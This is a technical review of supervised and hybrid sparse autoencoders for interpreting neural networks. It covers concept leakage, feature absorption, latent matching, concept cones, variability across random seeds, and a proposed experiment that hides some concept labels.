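The reserved latent predicts the label perfectly, but deleting it hardly changes the model's behaviour. Deleting the two free latents lowers the probability of a flag to 0.04. Neither the label loss nor the reserved latent's accuracy reveals this concept leakage.

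The Feature Monosemanticity Score would detect only part of the leakage. If half the texts are harmless, the rest are split evenly between insults and threats, and one free latent detects insults while another detects threats, either latent alone classifies 75% of the texts correctly. The local score is then a fairly good 0.50, even though a classifier that used both latents would be right every time. A leakage test should therefore use all the free latents together.

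*SAEmnesia* (2025), which trains supervised SAEs to erase concepts from image generators, reports that the best latent for an object classifies images about as well as all the latents together. The reserved latent in the toxicity example would pass that test too. SAEmnesia also removes objects from generated images, but it uses a multiplier of −1. If the multiplier scales the latent directly, it reverses the latent's contribution instead of deleting it, which could outweigh copies of the concept elsewhere.

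### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

The term comes from research on concept bottlenecks, where it usually refers to the opposite fault, in which a labelled unit carries information beyond its own concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit because the name helps it classify a person as male. Such leakage can leave accuracy intact, which makes it hard to notice. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces it to soft labels, which are concept predictions such as 0.7 instead of a plain yes or no, because the exact value can encode other information.

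If $c$ are the true concepts, $\hat{c}$ the model's concept units and $y$ the final label, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

This is how much the units reduce uncertainty about the label once the true concepts are known. Conditioning on the true concepts matters because concepts are often correlated, and a unit for one then legitimately carries information about another.

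However, a model can score low without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed a related measure for four designs, with one random seed each. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept units scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002 only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

The result closest to a hybrid dictionary comes from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), which argues that some leakage is necessary whenever the list of concepts is incomplete. Its main example is a model that identifies bird species from 22 labelled units and 500 free ones. Trained in the usual way, the model hardly improved when the experimenter corrected its concept predictions, because the classifier had learned to rely on the free units.

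He fixed this with an extra loss. During training, the true labels $c$ replace the model's concept predictions, and the classifier $f$ must still give the right species:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)$$

Here $g$ is the part of the model that computes the units. With this loss, corrections worked. Accuracy before any correction was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck designed to prevent leakage. The labelled units were about equally accurate in both models. The species classifiers also relied on similar concepts. Of the five units with the largest weights for a species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, almost as many as two leak-free models trained from different seeds (4.5). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

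So labelled units can still matter alongside free ones if training includes interventions. But $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}$ inserts only correct labels, which agree with any copy of the concept in the free units. An interchange intervention inserts a value that contradicts the input, so a surviving copy could restore the old answer. The swap loss would penalize this directly.

### What it costs to prevent leakage

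One remedy is to make the labelled units binary, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an improvised limit on how much information can pass. In a dictionary, a binary toxicity latent could not record how toxic a text is, so free latents would have to record the degree. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reviews another diagnosis, that bottlenecks are too small and need additional unlabelled concepts. Hybrid dictionaries already have free latents for this purpose. These keep unrelated information out of the labelled latents, but they also leave room for second copies of the labelled concepts.

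Orthogonality terms push the free directions to be perpendicular to the supervised ones. This would work well in the toxicity example, because the insult and threat latents could no longer contribute to $t$ and the reserved latent would have to supply all of it. But the benefit depends on the reserved direction being the one the later layers use. An orthogonality term also restricts only what the free latents write into the activation, not when they fire, so a classifier could still read toxicity from them.

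Independence terms act on the latents' activity, and they make it harder for free latents to discover concepts that correlate with the labelled ones. Suppose half of all texts are toxic, and profanity occurs in 80% of the toxic texts and 20% of the others. A free latent that detects profanity perfectly then has a covariance of $0.40 - 0.50 \times 0.50 = 0.15$ with the toxicity latent. A covariance penalty discourages this latent, even though it represents a real, unlabelled concept. The penalty instead favours a latent for something like "more profanity than the toxicity of the text would suggest", which is harder to recognise.

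An adversarial term would go further by training a classifier to predict the labelled concept from the free latents, while training the dictionary to make that classifier fail. This can remove non-linear traces that covariance misses. However, it needs a second network, protects only against classifiers about as good as that one, and puts even more pressure on correlated concepts such as profanity.

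### Feature absorption

The earlier example of Paris and Geneva included a case of feature absorption. In the merged dictionary, the latent for "people speak French" fired for Geneva but not for Paris, because the latent for France already represented that information. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in language models, where a latent for words starting with "s" may not fire on "short" and "small" because each of these words has its own latent.

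They show why sparsity causes it. Let an activation contain a general feature of size $z_1$ and a perpendicular, specific one of size $z_2$. If the specific latent absorbs a share $\alpha$ of the general feature, the latents for that activation add up to

$$(1-\alpha)\,z_1 + \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$$

With both sizes equal to 1, the sum falls from 2.00 without absorption to 1.62 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\alpha = 1$, so the L1 penalty rewards every increase in absorption. A top-K rule rewards complete absorption, because one active latent then represents both features and another latent can be active in place of the second. The argument assumes equally good reconstruction, which a single fixed direction can provide only if the ratio of the two features' sizes is roughly constant across activations.

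Jin and colleagues' remedy needs no labels. They square each latent's activations, sum the squares over a whole batch, take the square root, and add up the results across latents. They apply this penalty to latents with similar directions. For nine activations with only the general feature and one with both, the ordinary penalty is lower with absorption (10.41 against 11.00), while the batch version is lower with separate latents (4.16 against 4.41). Their proof requires the general feature to be strong enough relative to the specific one, a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked in their trained SAEs.

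The usual test for absorption, which *AbsTopK* (2025) summarizes from SAEBench, is based on spelling:

1. Train a linear probe to recognise a word's first letter from the model's activations.
2. Find the SAE's main latent or latents for that letter.
3. Collect the words for which the probe succeeds but the main latents fail.
4. Among these, look for other latents that point at least slightly in the probe's direction and account for at least 40% of the activation's component along it.

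This changes how to read the absorption scores that Härle and colleagues reported for G-SAE. Its reserved latents stood for toxicity, style and personal information, and it had no labels for first letters. The large changes in those scores therefore concern the free latents, whether higher or lower scores are better. They do not measure whether other latents absorbed parts of the labelled concepts.

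No experiment seems to have measured how supervision affects absorption in the free latents, but the losses suggest that absorption should fall. If a supervised latent for "starts with s" must fire on "short", also encoding the letter in the free latent for "short" doesn't lower the loss. This protection is weaker in SCAR, because the supervised latent can stop contributing to the reconstruction, leaving the free latent to encode the letter as it would without supervision.

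Supervision may also shift absorption onto the free latents. Suppose "phone number" is a supervised concept and a free latent represents digits in general. The label loss keeps the phone latent on for every phone number, but the reconstruction and sparsity terms determine its direction. Their combined value is lower if that direction includes the digits, because the free latent can then stay off. The supervised latent would look flawless, while the free one would come to represent "digits, except in phone numbers". An investigator could detect this by checking whether free latents tend to wrongly stay off on inputs where supervised latents fire.

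### Matching free latents to human annotations

Scoring free latents requires some record of which concepts are present. Klotz and colleagues use human annotations and allow one attribute to correspond to several latents. Their matching method treats each latent as on or off. It picks the latent that best fits the attribute, sets aside the images this latent explains, and looks for another latent to fit the rest. It stops when the $F_1$ score no longer improves, or at three latents by default.

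Suppose six birds have striped bellies. One latent fires on four of them and another on the remaining two, and neither fires on any other bird. The better latent has an $F_1$ of 0.80 by itself, and the two together have an $F_1$ of 1. A larger dictionary has more chances to match a concept by accident, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE.

They then test the matched latents on their edited image pairs. For edits that replace one attribute with another, the score is the average change in the latents for the added attribute minus the average change in those for the removed one, so a perfect response scores 2. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

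A high matching score did not always mean a high score on edited pairs. For top-K SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for bird photographs, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, but the score on edited pairs peaked early and then dropped sharply. The edits also changed latents matched to attributes that should have stayed the same, by an average of 0.21 for the birds and 0.12 for everyday scenes, where 1 is a complete switch.

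Both steps would suit a hybrid dictionary. Matching only the free latents to attributes that received no supervision would measure rediscovery, and editing a supervised attribute while watching the free latents would expose leakage. However, the method cannot score a latent for anything the annotators left out, and rare attributes are difficult. For purple underparts, none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents showed the attribute.

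### Concept cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare a supervised and an unsupervised dictionary as wholes. A dictionary's concept cone is the set of all vectors that its directions can produce with coefficients of zero or more. To see how far an SAE contains a concept bottleneck's directions $v_i$, they solve

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \lVert v_i - \alpha^{\top} D_{\mathrm{SAE}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_1$$

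where the rows of $D_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ are the SAE's directions. Coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt vectors divided by that of the originals.

Coverage alone was misleading. On ImageNet activations from DINOv2, a trained top-K SAE scored 0.01 and a randomly initialized one scored 0.87. Random directions spread widely and can produce almost anything if enough of them contribute. In two dimensions, for example, the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) combine to give (1, 0) exactly, so their cone contains that concept although neither latent represents it.

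Rocchi and colleagues therefore add measures based on activity. A linear map from the SAE's latents to the bottleneck's concept activations had an $R^2$ of 0.77 for the trained SAE and 0.27 for the random one. On the smaller bird dataset with a ResNet-50, the random SAE still reached 0.85, and the trained one 0.96. So if a hybrid's free latents can jointly predict a hidden concept, that is weak evidence that any of them discovered it.

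### How much dictionaries differ between random seeds

Comparing a hybrid with an ordinary SAE is difficult because two ordinary SAEs also differ from each other. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs give almost the same directions and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that stable directions are not enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well with the same directions and still activate different latents on the same input.

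Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, studied the problem on artificial activations with known directions. They paired learned directions with true ones to maximize total similarity. For top-K SAEs, the average cosine similarity was 0.98 when there were about 3,000 true directions and 0.18 when there were about 12,000. Across their settings, agreement between seeds correlated strongly with recovery of the truth (0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes). Their method replaces the encoder with a separate optimization for each input. On real vision and language models, it raised agreement between seeds by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for codes over the average of six SAE designs.

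If an ordinary SAE finds a concept in 60% of training runs, a single hybrid has a 40% chance of missing it even if supervision has no effect, so one miss doesn't show that supervision is the cause. The chance that five hybrids all miss it is about 1%. Agreement between seeds should also be measured on the free latents alone, because labels make the supervised latents similar across seeds, and including them would make the dictionary look more stable than it is.

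### A test with hidden concepts

The most direct way to test whether the free latents discover anything is to hide some labels. No published study appears to have done this with a hybrid sparse dictionary, but there are related experiments on its parts.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on SAEs without any supervised latents in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the SAEs on ImageNet and used object labels from another dataset, ADE20K, only for evaluation. For 26% of the ADE20K classes, at least one latent reached an average precision of 0.3 or higher, compared with 8% of classes for principal components. They call this controlled rediscovery and leave the search for unknown phenomena to future work.

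The idea that free latents will pick up whatever the labels omit predates the use of SAEs to interpret language models. *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (2014) trained autoencoders in which some latents predicted the class of an image, such as the digit 5, and the others had to encode the rest, such as its slant and width. *Semi-Unsupervised Learning* (2019) gives a reason to doubt this idea, because a similar model did poorly on classes that had no labels. Labels for some digits did not lead the model to represent the other digits in the same way.

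The 24 kinds of personal information used for G-SAE would suit a test on language models:

1. Divide the 24 kinds into four groups of six. Hide one group at a time and supervise the other 18 kinds, so that every kind is hidden once.
2. Train the hybrid, an ordinary SAE, and a control hybrid with shuffled labels. Give all three the same data, sparsity and number of free latents, and use at least five seeds for each.
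3. Remove the supervised latents. For every hidden kind, score the best free latent and the best group of up to three on new text, and subtract the score of an untrained SAE.
4. Run interchange interventions on the matched latents to check that the model uses them.
5. Compare the difference between hybrid and ordinary SAE with the spread across seeds.

The comparison needs a good ordinary SAE. Härle and colleagues' unlabelled baseline on these data was weak, so a tie with it would mean little.

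The pattern of losses would also help identify their cause. If the hybrid loses "given name" only when "last name" has a supervised latent, the likely cause is absorption or an independence term. If the hybrid with shuffled labels loses the same concepts, the supervised term is taking up capacity whatever the labels mean.
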